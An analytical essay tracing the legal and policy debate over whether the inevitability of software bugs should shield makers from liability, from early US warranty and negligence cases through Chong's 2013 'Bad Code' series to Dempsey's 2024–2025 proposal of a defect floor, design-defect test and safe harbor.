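# The "All Software Has Bugs" Argument Against Liability, from Software to AI Errors

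## How inevitable bugs became an argument against liability, to 2012

Software liability is a software maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by faults in its programs. In the United States, that responsibility has been slight. Someone hurt by a defective ladder can usually sue the manufacturer, while a business that loses money to a defective program usually recovers little. Lawyers and engineers have argued over this difference for decades, and the oldest of the 123 writings covered in DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* dates from 1967. Defenders of software makers have argued throughout the debate that all software has bugs, so it would be unfair to make companies pay for them. In *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, the law professor Michael Scott (2008) reported that vendors made this argument "often successfully".

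In a strong version of the argument, any program large enough to be useful contains mistakes that no affordable amount of care would remove. Careful and careless makers both ship bugs, so a bug by itself proves little about the maker's conduct, and a court has no obvious way to tell a tolerable program from an unacceptable one. Customers also run identical copies, so one mistake can hurt many of them in the same week. The blog Paul's Pontifications (2007) argued that even if the law capped damages at a tenth of the purchase price, Microsoft was probably the only company with enough cash to survive an incident that hit half its users. Tightening up would help, it said, but no amount of checking would rule out "the occasional defect that blows everything wide open". Insurance is the usual answer to rare, large losses, but it works badly when the losses all arrive together.

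This argument combines three claims, and a reply to one may not answer the others. The impossibility claim is that nobody can make defect-free software, so its makers should not be liable for defects. The line-drawing claim is that no workable legal test separates unacceptably flawed software from software that is good enough. The innovation claim is that liability would raise costs and slow or stop useful new products.

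### Why large programs contain defects

The engineering reasons for thinking bug-free software is impossible are mostly sound. Large programs have many parts, each written with assumptions about the others, and a change to one can break another that nobody thought to check. Separate programs also interfere with each other. *Bad Code* (Chong, 2013), a series of essays that rejects the argument against liability, gives the example of a Microsoft security update that conflicted with other companies' software and left some computers unable to start.

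Testing catches only some bugs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. A machine checking a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all, so testers check only a sample. Security testing is harder still because, as one writer quoted by Scott observes, the tester is trying to show that something does not exist. Scott also cites a 1998 press estimate that 7 percent of bug fixes were themselves faulty.

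Chong cites an estimate by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab Sustainable Computing Consortium that commercial software contains 20 to 30 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Windows XP has at least 40 million lines, and at that rate 40 million lines would contain 800,000 to 1.2 million bugs.

This estimate is only an illustration, because it applies an industry average to a single product rather than counting that product's bugs. It is also old, since Windows XP went on sale in 2001, though Chong gives no date for the estimate. Not all of those bugs are dangerous. Many affect only reliability or performance, and only some are vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a particular program that an attacker can exploit.

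Small programs are a partial exception to the impossibility claim. Engineers can write a specification, a precise description of what a program should do, and prove mathematically that the code meets it. In 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Windows XP was more than four thousand times as long. The team also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Such a proof cannot show that the specification itself is right, so a program can meet its specification and still be insecure if the people who wrote the specification didn't anticipate an attack.

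So some defects are unavoidable in practice, but that may not explain how many there are in shipped products. Scott lists seven reasons why vendors sold insecure software, and only two of them, complexity and the difficulty of testing, support the impossibility claim. The other five concern money and management, and a company that ships a bug for one of those reasons could have acted differently. They are pressure to release early, the cost of development and testing, poorly run projects, customers who cannot judge security before they buy, and the lack of serious business or legal risk to the vendor.

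### What a harmed user could sue for

American law offered a harmed user three main routes: warranty, negligence and products liability.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of goods. Sellers make some warranties expressly, and the law implies others, such as the promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The implied ones come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that nearly every state has enacted, and most courts treated software as goods under it. But Article 2 also lets a seller disclaim implied warranties and limit damages, for instance to the price paid. Software licences routinely included such terms. Courts generally enforced them unless they found them unconscionable, or grossly unfair, which they seldom did in deals between businesses. In *Mesa Business Equipment v. Ultimate* (1991), an office-supply company blamed defective software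 for its bankruptcy and sued for more than $2 million, but the disclaimers in its contracts defeated the entire claim.

When Scott wrote, no reported decision had unequivocally held a software vendor in breach of an express warranty either. One reason was that vendors avoided specific promises and disclaimed the ones they made. Another, according to a legal handbook that Scott quotes, was that courts read software warranties loosely because people generally agree that software "cannot be expected to perform perfectly".

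The argument that all software has bugs has much less force against negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Scott points out that a program can meet this standard without being free of errors. In *Invacare v. Sperry* (1984), a federal court in Ohio saw no reason to hold computer personnel to a lower standard than machinists, electricians or plumbers.

The line-drawing claim is the better defence on this route. Scott found no accepted test for deciding when a vendor of security software had breached its duty. Industry custom helps to decide this but is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for having no radio to receive weather forecasts, even though few tugs carried one. Hand later proposed a formula, B < PL, under which a precaution is due when its burden (B) is smaller than the probability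 of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Suppose a test costs $50,000 and would remove a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the test is negligent. B is hard to estimate for software because, if nobody knows where the bug is, the burden includes the cost of searching for it, and the search has no natural end.

A plaintiff who proved a breach of the standard of care could still lose because a hacker had committed the crime that caused the harm. Courts often hold that a third party's crime relieves whoever made it possible of responsibility, unless the crime was highly foreseeable.

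The impossibility claim matters most in products liability, the law of dangerously defective products. Under the 1965 version of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a seller could be strictly liable, meaning liable despite having taken "all possible care". The 1998 version kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. For a design defect, the plaintiff must instead show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

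Nobody had settled whether a coding error is a design defect or a manufacturing defect. Scott expected vendors to argue that coding is part of design, which would bring in something close to a negligence test. He expected customers to argue that design is finished before coding begins, so a coding error is a manufacturing defect. If the customers are right, the inevitability of bugs is no defence.

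Courts rarely reached that point, because they doubted whether software was a product. The 1998 *Restatement* defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. In a 2002 insurance dispute over America Online's software, a federal court in Virginia decided that software and data are not tangible because nobody can touch them. A Minnesota court had decided in 1991 that data on a lost computer tape was tangible. Also in 1991, a federal appeals court in California remarked in passing that software that fails to do its job might count as a product, as aeronautical charts already did.

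Finally, the economic loss rule limited both negligence and products liability claims, because it generally leaves purely financial harm to contract law rather than tort. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship turbines broke down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court refused recovery in tort because they had injured "no person or other property". A Texas appeals court applied the rule to software in *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000). An oil company had drilled a dry well after its contractor relied on a faulty mapping program, and it could not recover the cost from the program's maker in negligence. In 1994, another court treated a customer's lost data as part of the computer system that had failed, so even the destruction of records counted as economic loss. Scott thought this was wrong for separately sold software, because the customer,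 not the vendor, creates the data.

Few of these obstacles depend on whether the bug was avoidable. A vendor with a valid disclaimer wins even if a competent tester would have found the bug in an afternoon. Vendors could therefore often win in court without arguing that bugs are inevitable, but they needed that argument when somebody proposed to change the law.

### Proposals for change, 2003 to 2009

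In early 2003, the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published *Two views on security software liability* (Ryan and Heckman, 2003), a pair of articles subtitled *Let the legal system decide*, by Daniel Ryan, and *Using the right legal tools*, by Carey Heckman. An abstract for the pair, apparently Heckman's, rejects product liability as the wrong instrument but concedes that developers "must do better". It proposes criminal prosecution and punitive damages for those who knowingly sell software with security flaws, and possibly bounties for finding flaws and an independent laboratory to test programs. This position differs considerably from the impossibility claim because it makes punishment depend on what the seller knew.

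In *Liability changes everything* (2003), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that software vendors were acting rationally when they neglected security, because good security took money and time and limited features, while customers bore the losses from bad security. He thought vendors should share the blame with the attacker, the person who wrote the attack tool and the owner of the network, much as courts divide responsibility after car accidents. In a 2003 passage that he reprinted in *On Software Liabilities* (2024), he compared software to restaurants, which nobody thinks should be exempt from all liability just because they cannot eliminate every food-safety risk.

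The comparison shows that the impossibility of bug-free software does not justify blanket immunity. It is less helpful for deciding where liability should begin, because courts judging a kitchen can draw on long experience and settled hygiene rules, and software had little of either in 2003. Schneier accepted much of the prediction about innovation but disputed that it was bad news, because he wanted vendors to cut features and lengthen development cycles. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004) questioned whether lawsuits would produce safer software at all.

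Schneier's case had more success in London. In August 2007 the Science and Technology Committee of the House of Lords, Britain's upper house, recommended that the government explore vendor liability at the European level. Slides by Richard Clayton, the committee's adviser at the University of Cambridge, describe liability "where negligence can be demonstrated", with a fuller regime to follow in the longer term. Liability would apply regardless of the licence terms, according to *UK should introduce data breach notification law, say Lords* in Infosecurity Magazine. Tying liability to negligence answered the objection that bug-free software is impossible, and overriding licences meant vendors could not rely on disclaimers. Judges would decide what counted as negligence. Clayton wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that it might take "a decade or two" of cases before vendors knew whether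 they would be liable for, say, shipping a default password.

According to Clayton, almost every witness except Schneier had opposed the idea. One was the Linux developer Alan Cox, who thought that developers had an ethical duty to make code secure but should not be legally liable for it, as reported in OSNews' *Linux guru argues against security liability*. The Home Office's *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report from the House of Lords* (2007) relied on the innovation claim, saying that discussion could continue in Europe provided that any change did not reduce the quality of software on sale or "the incentives to innovate". It did not estimate either effect. The discussion then gradually ended. According to the follow-up to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Personal Internet Security*, a minister told the committee in 2008 that the European review of consumer law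 was unlikely to cover the matter.

The American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the *Restatements*, proposed something narrower. Its draft *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* included a warranty that vendors could not disclaim, which OStatic's *ALI Asked to Reconsider Proposed Principles of Software Contracts by Linux Foundation* (2009) worded as "no material hidden defects". The warranty was aimed at vendors that shipped software they knew was defective, as snydeq's news summary *Examining Software Liability In the Open Source Community* (2009) explained. The Register's *Linux group, Microsoft form unholy alliance against US lawyers* (2009) left out "hidden" and described a warranty of "no material defects", which sounds like a demand for near-perfect code. The omission matters because a vendor cannot argue that a bug was impossible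 to find if it had already found it.

If liability depends on whether a vendor knew about a bug, somebody must still decide which bugs are material, because vendors knowingly ship many minor ones. One reader in the discussion under snydeq's summary also suspected that companies would respond to such a rule by testing less.

Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually opponents, wrote jointly to the institute on 14 May 2009 asking for a delay. In *Different Business Models, Common Concerns*, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Horacio Gutierrez (2009), objected that parts of the draft departed from existing law and could disrupt a well-functioning market. The Linux Foundation (2009) feared "a tremendous amount of unnecessary litigation" that would undermine the sharing of technology. Open-source projects were particularly worried because many unpaid contributors may have contributed to a single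 defect and the draft's exemption for free software was vague. These objections concerned innovation and where the draft drew its lines, and neither organisation's statement quantified the expected harm.

The institute adopted the *Principles* on 19 May 2009, but they do not bind courts. When Chong wrote about the subject four years later, judges were still interpreting licences in a way that let vendors disclaim almost all liability for defects.

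## Jane Chong's "Bad Code" series, 2013

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published Chong's series in weekly parts on a feed it ran at The New Republic magazine, starting on 3 October 2013. Chong did not dispute that all software has bugs, but she argued that Congress and the courts should hold software makers liable for some of the harm that insecure code causes.

In Part II, Chong calls perfectly secure software a "pipe dream" and agrees that nobody can make a program of any real size free of vulnerabilities. Besides size, she points out that companies connect old systems to an internet they were never built for, and that plug-ins and updates keep changing programs after release. But she rejects this as a reason to excuse makers from liability, because software could be much safer without being flawless.

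Suppose a company ships a program with 1,000 vulnerabilities when reasonable care would have left 200. The 200 unavoidable ones do not excuse the other 800. Like Schneier's restaurant comparison, this answers the case for blanket immunity. But an attacker usually harms a customer through one particular vulnerability, and the practical difficulty for a court is deciding whether reasonable care would have removed that one. Chong takes up this difficulty, the line-drawing claim, only in Part V.

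### Evidence that software could be safer

Her best evidence is the buffer overflow. This bug occurs when a program copies data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. The excess overwrites the neighbouring data, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can take control of the program. Programmers have long known that they can prevent this by checking the length first or using a language that does so automatically. Buffer overflows were still among the most common and serious vulnerabilities in 2013. Chong calls the bug "entirely preventable" and blames its persistence on "systemic dysfunction".

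Chong is right that any single overflow can be prevented. Preventing all of them in tens of millions of lines of code is much harder, since one missed check is enough to cause an overflow, and even a careful maker might miss a few. Still, a court can judge a familiar mistake with a known remedy more easily than a new kind of bug.

Chong also cites the security company Qualys, which found in data from 40 million scans that 10 percent of vulnerabilities caused 90 percent of exposures. If so, makers could remove most of the danger without removing most of the bugs. But the figure doesn't show that makers could have known in advance which vulnerabilities would matter. Some of the concentration may also reflect popularity, because a flaw in a widely used program turns up in more scans.

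Chong uses aviation to compare software made under strict rules with software made without them. Commercial aircraft software has to meet DO-178C, an avionics standard for how developers plan, test and document their work, but drone software did not have to meet it. In 2010 a software fault caused U.S. Navy operators to briefly lose control of a drone, which flew into restricted airspace around Washington. Chong concludes that the industry can work in a disciplined way but often doesn't have to.

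She gives no failure rates or costs for either kind of software, so the comparison shows little about how much the standard improves safety. DO-178C also mainly addresses accidental failure rather than deliberate attack, and regulators enforce it before an aircraft flies, whereas liability applies after the harm. The example is therefore better evidence that makers can follow a demanding process than that lawsuits would lead them to adopt one.

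Chong goes further and argues that the difficulty of security weighs in favour of liability, because makers will neglect security if it is hard and they pay little when it fails. She borrows the programmer Ward Cunningham's term "technical debt", meaning the future cost of shortcuts in code, and points out that software makers run up the debt while their users pay it. Her argument depends mainly on this cost-shifting. If makers already paid for the harm, difficulty alone would be a weak reason to add liability.

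### Did the courts accept the impossibility claim?

In Part IV, Chong argues that they did. Judges knew that nobody could make software free of vulnerabilities, she says, so they tended to treat customers' expectations of security as unreasonable. Her main example is a 2011 decision by a federal court in Texas about Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor. Hackers had stolen the details of 130 million accounts, and nine banks sued over the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraudulent charges. She quotes the court's remark that relying on a guarantee of "absolute data security" would be unreasonable as a matter of law.

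The court did say this, but its ruling was more mixed than her account suggests. The law professor Tushnet (2011) explained in *Bank plaintiffs mostly lose data breach-based claims against processor* that the court found some of Heartland's statements definite enough to support a claim of negligent misrepresentation. These included statements that it kept its security updates current and encrypted stored card numbers. The claims based on those statements failed because the banks had not explained how they relied on them, but the court let the banks try again. It dismissed their negligence claim because it held that the card networks' own rules were the proper route to compensation.

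A month before the series began, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals revived the banks' negligence claim in *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013). It held that under New Jersey law the economic loss rule did not bar the claim at that early stage. The court reasoned that Heartland's liability would not be boundless, because Heartland knew which banks would lose money if it was careless. The court did not decide whether Heartland had been careless, and its reasoning did not depend on whether perfect security was possible.

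Chong also quotes an earlier decision on which the Texas court had relied, the federal district court in Maine's *In Re Hannaford Bros. Co. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2009). Hackers had stolen up to 4.2 million card numbers from Hannaford, a grocery chain, and the judge refused to find an implied promise to prevent "every intrusion under any circumstances whatsoever". His example was a robber holding the company's computer staff at gunpoint. But in a part of the same passage that Chong does not quote, he said a jury could find an implied promise to take reasonable measures to protect card data, and that these might include meeting industry standards.

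The First Circuit's *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers Co* (2011) upheld that part of the decision but revived the customers' negligence and contract claims for some of the money they had reasonably spent to limit the damage. So in Hannaford's case the courts rejected a demand for perfection but kept a duty of reasonable care, which is close to what Chong sought. She uses the rulings to explain why customers could not enforce implied warranties of security, but Hannaford's customers lost on implied warranty partly because the statutory warranty they invoked covers the goods sold, and Hannaford had sold them groceries. Neither Hannaford nor Heartland was a software vendor defending its product, so both cases are indirect evidence of how courts treat vendors.

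A lawsuit against Sony fits her account better. In 2012 a federal court in California rejected a claim that the company had misrepresented its network security. Sony's privacy policy had said that the security was not perfect, and this general truth about software worked much like a disclaimer. Other users lost for reasons unrelated to whether security can be perfect. When hackers stole LinkedIn members' password data, a court dismissed the case partly because paying members had the same privacy policy as free ones and so had not shown that they had paid for security.

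One version of the impossibility argument still holds. *Class Action Lawsuit Against Heartland Dismissed*, by the law firm Hunton, describes a 2009 case over Heartland's public statements. The court reasoned that a breach does not prove that a company neglected security, because attackers may overcome good defences. A negligence rule is consistent with this reasoning, since it requires the injured party to show more than the breach.

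### From accident-proof cars to safer ones

Car makers had once made a similar argument. Roy Evans died when another car hit the left side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon and the side collapsed on him. His widow sued General Motors for leaving out the side frame rails that some other cars had. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), a divided federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled against her because a manufacturer had no duty to make a car "accident-proof". The majority said that colliding was not a car's intended purpose, even if the maker could foresee it. It added that General Motors could also foresee that some cars would end up in water, but nobody expected it to fit pontoons.

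Barbara Evans had asked for side rails, however, not an accident-proof car. Judge Roger Kiley, dissenting, thought the company owed drivers reasonable protection in foreseeable accidents that careful driving could not avoid.

Two years later, another appeals court took Kiley's view in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on collision had driven the steering shaft of a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair into Erling Larsen's head. The Eighth Circuit agreed that manufacturers did not have to design an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water", but it required them to take reasonable care to reduce the injuries that collisions cause. One of its reasons was that collisions are "statistically inevitable", a point that had helped the manufacturer in the earlier case.

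Under this duty, General Motors would be liable only for the injuries its design added to those the crash would have caused anyway. The court sent the case back without finding the Corvair's design negligent. By 1977 most courts that had considered the question accepted this approach. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), the Seventh Circuit acknowledged that its earlier rule was in "a distinct minority" and abandoned it.

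Chong argues that courts could treat software the same way, as something a maker can design to reduce vulnerabilities without eliminating them. The reasoning applies well to software, since a company that encrypts stored data, for example, limits the damage from a break-in it failed to prevent. But the law is harder to apply. Larsen had a head injury, so the economic loss rule did not bar his claim, and he could compare the Corvair with cars whose steering shafts moved back less in a crash. Software attacks are also usually deliberate crimes, which most collisions are not. Chong warns against relying too much on the comparison with cars, because "software" covers everything from video games to aircraft navigation and the possible harms vary far more.

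### Could users and markets fix the problem?

Part III of Chong's series explains why the market doesn't give makers a reason to produce secure software without a change in the law, as it would if buyers could recognise such software and were willing to pay for it. She compares computer users to Mary Mallon, the New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, who infected the households she worked for while remaining healthy herself. Criminals hijack computers and assemble them into networks called botnets, which they use to attack other people. By one estimate she cites, 10 percent of U.S. computers had been hijacked in this way, and their owners often neither noticed nor suffered much.

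Users also know too little to choose well. In a 2012 Skype-commissioned survey of about 350,000 people, 40 percent of adults did not update their software when prompted. Security flaws tend to stay hidden until a program has become popular, and by then switching to another is hard.

Chong's opponents can also use one of her figures. She reports that about 90 percent of successful exploits hit unpatched systems. Where the maker had already issued a fix, the user had the last chance to prevent the harm. Chong replies that people are predictably slow to install patches, so a national policy shouldn't depend on users to do so promptly. This is persuasive for households but less so for a large company with its own security staff. A court could reasonably reduce the damages awarded to such a company if it ignored an urgent patch for months.

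Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute had more faith in users. He argued in 2005 that too much liability for internet providers would erode users' habits of self-help and suppress a growing market for security services. Chong applies his reasoning to software makers, though the remarks she quotes do not mention them. The reasoning is weaker for software makers, because they wrote the flaw that let an attack succeed, while a provider only carries the attack. Harper's worry about incentives still deserves an answer, since people who expect compensation may take less care.

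The security expert Daniel Geer concluded that users should be responsible for security by ruling out the alternatives. He thought that making internet providers responsible would require them to inspect everyone's traffic, and that making the government responsible would lead to licences for going online. Making software manufacturers responsible, he thought, would require a digital version of the Food and Drug Administration to set standards. Chong answers that several parties can share responsibility, as they do for physical safety, where people lock their own doors but still expect restaurants to serve safe food. Her answer removes the need to choose a single party, but Geer was right that somebody would have to set the standards. He later moved towards her position. In a speech at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014, he proposed product liability for software makers unless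 they gave customers the source code and the freedom to disable parts of it.

### An adjustable liability regime

Roger Grimes, another security writer, feared that if all software has bugs, every vendor "from one-person shops to global conglomerate corporations" would be liable for unintentional mistakes. Chong calls this a straw man, because liability doesn't have to cover every vulnerability. Her reply is fair if the objection is to strict liability for all bugs. But negligence is usually an unintentional mistake, so her own proposal would still make vendors liable for some unintentional mistakes. A one-person shop could also go bankrupt defending a lawsuit it would eventually have won.

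Part V describes a regime with several settings that lawmakers could adjust:

- **Use.** Software in life-critical systems and critical infrastructure would have to meet stricter standards than ordinary commercial software. Makers would be liable for harm from products that deviated from the standards or for flaws they did not fix in time.
- **Conduct.** Courts would judge negligence by whether the maker followed security standards during development. They would not count vulnerabilities, because a high count may only mean that a program is popular and many people have searched it for flaws.
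- **Defence.** A maker that followed best practices, such as regular independent audits, could use that as a defence.
- **Source code.** Contributors to open-source projects would not be liable, because users can inspect and change the code themselves. Makers of free but closed software could be liable when users "pay" with their personal data.

Lawmakers would also have to restrict the disclaimers in licences. They could choose between private lawsuits and government fines. Chong points to a 2006 Indiana statute as a model of a narrow duty. It required database owners to tell people about security breaches. The state attorney general could enforce it, but customers could not sue.

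Chong answers the line-drawing claim by proposing that courts judge the process. A court can check whether a company reviewed its code or commissioned an audit much more easily than it can decide how many bugs are too many. However, a company can complete a checklist and still ship a bad product, which is one reason Jim Dempsey later preferred to judge the product itself. Chong also expects the industry to help develop the practices that would protect it from lawsuits. That gives industry custom more weight than *The T.J. Hooper* did, and the defence she proposes would be safer if someone outside the industry approved the standards. She admits that reliably demonstrating negligence is "the tricky part" and does not provide a test for it.

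Her reason for exempting open source is hard to reconcile with Part III, because most people who cannot judge the security of a finished program cannot judge it by reading the source code either. Her other concern, that clumsy liability rules could burden code as a form of speech, does not depend on users' expertise. Neither reason obviously justifies exempting a company that sells a product containing open-source code.

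### What liability has done to innovation elsewhere

Chong accepts that liability would mean higher prices and slower releases for users. She thinks this would cost less than cleaning up after insecure software, but she doesn't estimate either cost or provide measurements for the innovation claim. Economists have measured the effect of liability in other industries, and their results depend on how much liability there is and who bears it.

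W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing firms that faced different expected liability costs. At low and moderate levels, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research and development and introduced more new products. At very high levels, the effect turned negative. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to make them safer.

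These results count against the prediction that any liability slows innovation, and they fit Chong's view that the level of liability matters. But the firms made physical goods, and their liability was mostly for injuries. A software maker faces the risk that one flaw will harm a large share of its customers at once, which could push its expected costs into the range where the effect was negative. Comparisons between firms also leave some doubt about whether liability caused the effect, because inventive firms may attract more lawsuits by selling unfamiliar products. And more research spending does not necessarily produce more useful features, since some of it may pay for safety work, which Schneier wanted even if it slowed releases.

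In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability risk had a large negative effect on innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied material for them. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting for implants then fell by roughly a third relative to patenting for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting in polymers showed no significant change.

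This design gives stronger evidence of causation because the risk increased suddenly and in one part of the device industry. The suppliers earned little from implants and could easily leave the market, but implant makers could not easily replace them. Volunteers and small firms that write software components for much larger products are in a similar position. If a court could hold an unpaid contributor liable for a bank's losses, the contributor might stop, and every product that used the component would suffer. That is a better argument for Chong's open-source exemption than the one she gives, and it would also support protecting some small suppliers of closed components. It applies less to a large vendor selling its main product, which would lose far more revenue by leaving the market. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in software, where companies release many new products and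 features without patenting them.

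## The federal liability proposal and Jim Dempsey's standard, 2023 to 2026

Ten years after Chong's series, the federal government adopted much of her position. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, published in March 2023, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law making software companies liable for insecure products. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group set up by Congress, had proposed narrower liability in March 2020, for harm from known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

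The White House accepted the premise of the impossibility claim, writing that "even the most advanced software security programs cannot prevent all vulnerabilities", but it still wanted to hold companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. It said too many vendors ignored good development practice, shipped products with insecure default settings or known vulnerabilities, and used third-party code without checking where it came from. A company can avoid all of these failures even if it can't eliminate every bug.

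Under the proposed law, companies with market power could no longer fully disclaim liability by contract, and software for high-risk uses would have to meet a higher standard of care. A safe harbor would shield companies that developed and maintained their software securely. Open-source developers would not be responsible for components that someone else put into a commercial product. As worded, the limit on disclaimers might still let a small vendor disclaim everything, and a large one might comply by accepting liability only up to the purchase price.

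The White House also said that companies must be free to innovate and predicted that its plan would preserve that freedom, but it did not estimate the costs. It did not say which precautions were reasonable either, so the line-drawing claim remained unanswered.

### A floor, a defect test and a safe harbor

Jim Dempsey teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley and advises a Stanford technology policy program. In *Standards for Software Liability*, from January 2024, he proposed an answer to a question that he argued warranty, negligence, products liability and certification all raise: "How buggy is too buggy?" A law that banned warranty disclaimers, for example, would still have to specify what quality the vendor was promising.

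Dempsey did not want to leave the standard to the courts alone. In the Lawfare podcast *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), he said that courts had spent decades judging car safety case by case before federal standards arrived, and that software security was too urgent to wait that long. Juries also don't explain their verdicts. A jury form may record only that a product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the maker owes, so other companies learn little about what to change. He preferred concrete rules, like the one that a lawnmower's blade must stop within three seconds.

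The floor of Dempsey's scheme is a set of mistakes that no product should contain. He based it on weaknesses, which are general types of mistakes that produce vulnerabilities in many products, rather than on individual vulnerabilities. Researchers had catalogued hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities, and the total was growing by about 25,000 a year. The list of weaknesses kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that works mainly for the federal government, had only 934 entries.

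Dempsey wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to choose the most concrete of the 934 weaknesses for the floor after public consultation, perhaps a few dozen and at most about a hundred. CISA already published the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often and had begun tracing them to their underlying weaknesses. If a product contained a weakness on the floor, its maker would be liable almost automatically for the resulting harm.

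No list can cover every bad design, so above the floor Dempsey would use the design-defect test from products liability law, which asks whether the maker failed to use a reasonable alternative that would have added little cost. Courts would apply this test case by case, and Dempsey thought this was unavoidable.

The safe harbor would then protect makers from liability for hard-to-detect flaws above the floor if they had followed sound development practices. These practices include keeping a record of every outside component, checking code with analysis tools, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program random inputs to see whether it breaks. The maker's process also mattered under Chong's negligence standard, but Dempsey judges the product first and uses the process only as a defence.

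Dempsey did not think the existing federal guide was good enough to serve as a liability standard. Under the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers are supposed to identify their risks, set security requirements and track them, but they decide for themselves what the risks and requirements are. A company that underestimates the danger can therefore choose weak protections, document them carefully and still comply. Dempsey wanted a government agency to approve a more specific standard.

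He also proposed that a maker be liable only if an attacker had exploited the flaw and caused harm that the law compensates. Otherwise, he feared, people would search programs for harmless bugs and sue over them, much as some companies buy patents to sue. He called this limit "a big give to industry".

### Three flaws under the scheme

Suppose a company sells an office router with the password "admin" on every unit, and an attacker uses it to steal a customer's files. If the floor includes default passwords, the customer has to prove only the flaw, the break-in and the resulting loss. Thorough testing would not be a defense, because the safe harbor does not cover flaws on the floor. Vendors would know this from the published list before shipping, without the long wait for court rulings that Clayton had expected.

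Suppose a payroll program opens pictures that job applicants upload. The component that reads them has access to every salary record, so one malicious picture can expose all the records. The maker could have put the component in a sandbox, which limits what code can reach. If no rule in the liability floor covers this design, the customer has to prove that a sandbox would have stopped the attack without costing too much or slowing the program badly. The customer would have a strong case if the sandbox would have cost $50,000 and competitors already used one.

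The result is less clear if the payroll company had followed all the approved practices. Dempsey described the safe harbor as covering flaws that are hard to detect, so it might not cover the missing sandbox, which a reviewer could have noticed on a diagram. But Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, took the safe harbor to protect any vendor that met its requirements, so the design-defect test would matter only for companies that had skipped the practices. Under Dempsey's narrower reading, a court would have to decide how hard each flaw was to detect, which brings back part of the line-drawing problem.

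Finally, suppose a file-sharing program fails only when two people rename the same folder within a few milliseconds of each other during a backup. The maker fuzz-tested the program for weeks and hired outside auditors, but nobody found the flaw until an attacker did. The safe harbor would protect the maker, and the customer would bear the loss. Under Dempsey's scheme, the impossibility of writing bug-free software excuses a flaw like this one, but not the default password.

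### Can developers avoid the flaws on the floor?

Default passwords are an easy case because the maker puts them there deliberately. Dempsey also wanted the floor to include path traversal, a harder case. A website might build a file's location from a name typed by a user. If the user types "../../", which means "go up two folders", the site may open a file that was supposed to be private.

The security researcher Robert Graham objected that knowing how to fix this bug is different from knowing how to avoid it. Readers on Schneier's blog quoted him as saying that the programmer who writes a form for usernames may not know that another part of the system will later use the name in a file path. In Resilient Cyber's *Software*, Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known list of web security risks, objected more broadly that every type of vulnerability has examples ranging from "completely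 obvious to insanely complex". If so, automatic liability for a whole type would sometimes punish a company for a bug that careful developers would have missed.

One of Schneier's readers replied that programs should track the kind of data they handle and check it wherever they use it. If the code that opens files accepts only names that have passed a check, it doesn't matter where the names came from. Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, gave evidence for a similar approach from Google, which redesigned its programming tools so that text from users could not enter a web page or database query as code. In software built this way, Google nearly eliminated two common types of attack, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. This is good evidence that makers can sometimes remove a whole type of flaw without finding each instance, though path traversal was not one of the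 two types.

Buffer overflows are a harder case. They are memory-safety errors, a category that Lipner said accounted for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in major products. He took their persistence after 30 years of wide awareness as a sign that they are hard to remove. Dempsey attributed similar persistence to a failure to adopt known remedies. He noted that 15 weaknesses appeared on all of MITRE's annual lists of the most dangerous weaknesses from 2019 to 2023, and that 21 of the 25 on the 2024 list had also been on the 2023 list.

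The lists alone don't show which side is right, because a mistake can persist either because developers neglect it or because it is hard to prevent. Evidence from Google supports each side, depending on the code. Android 13, released in 2022, contained 1.5 million lines in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory-safety errors, and those lines had no such errors. But Google also had hundreds of millions of lines in the older languages C and C++, and researchers at Google and Apple had concluded that rewriting such code on a large scale was impractical. Dempsey reported that even supporters of careful development admit it cannot prevent every memory error in those languages.

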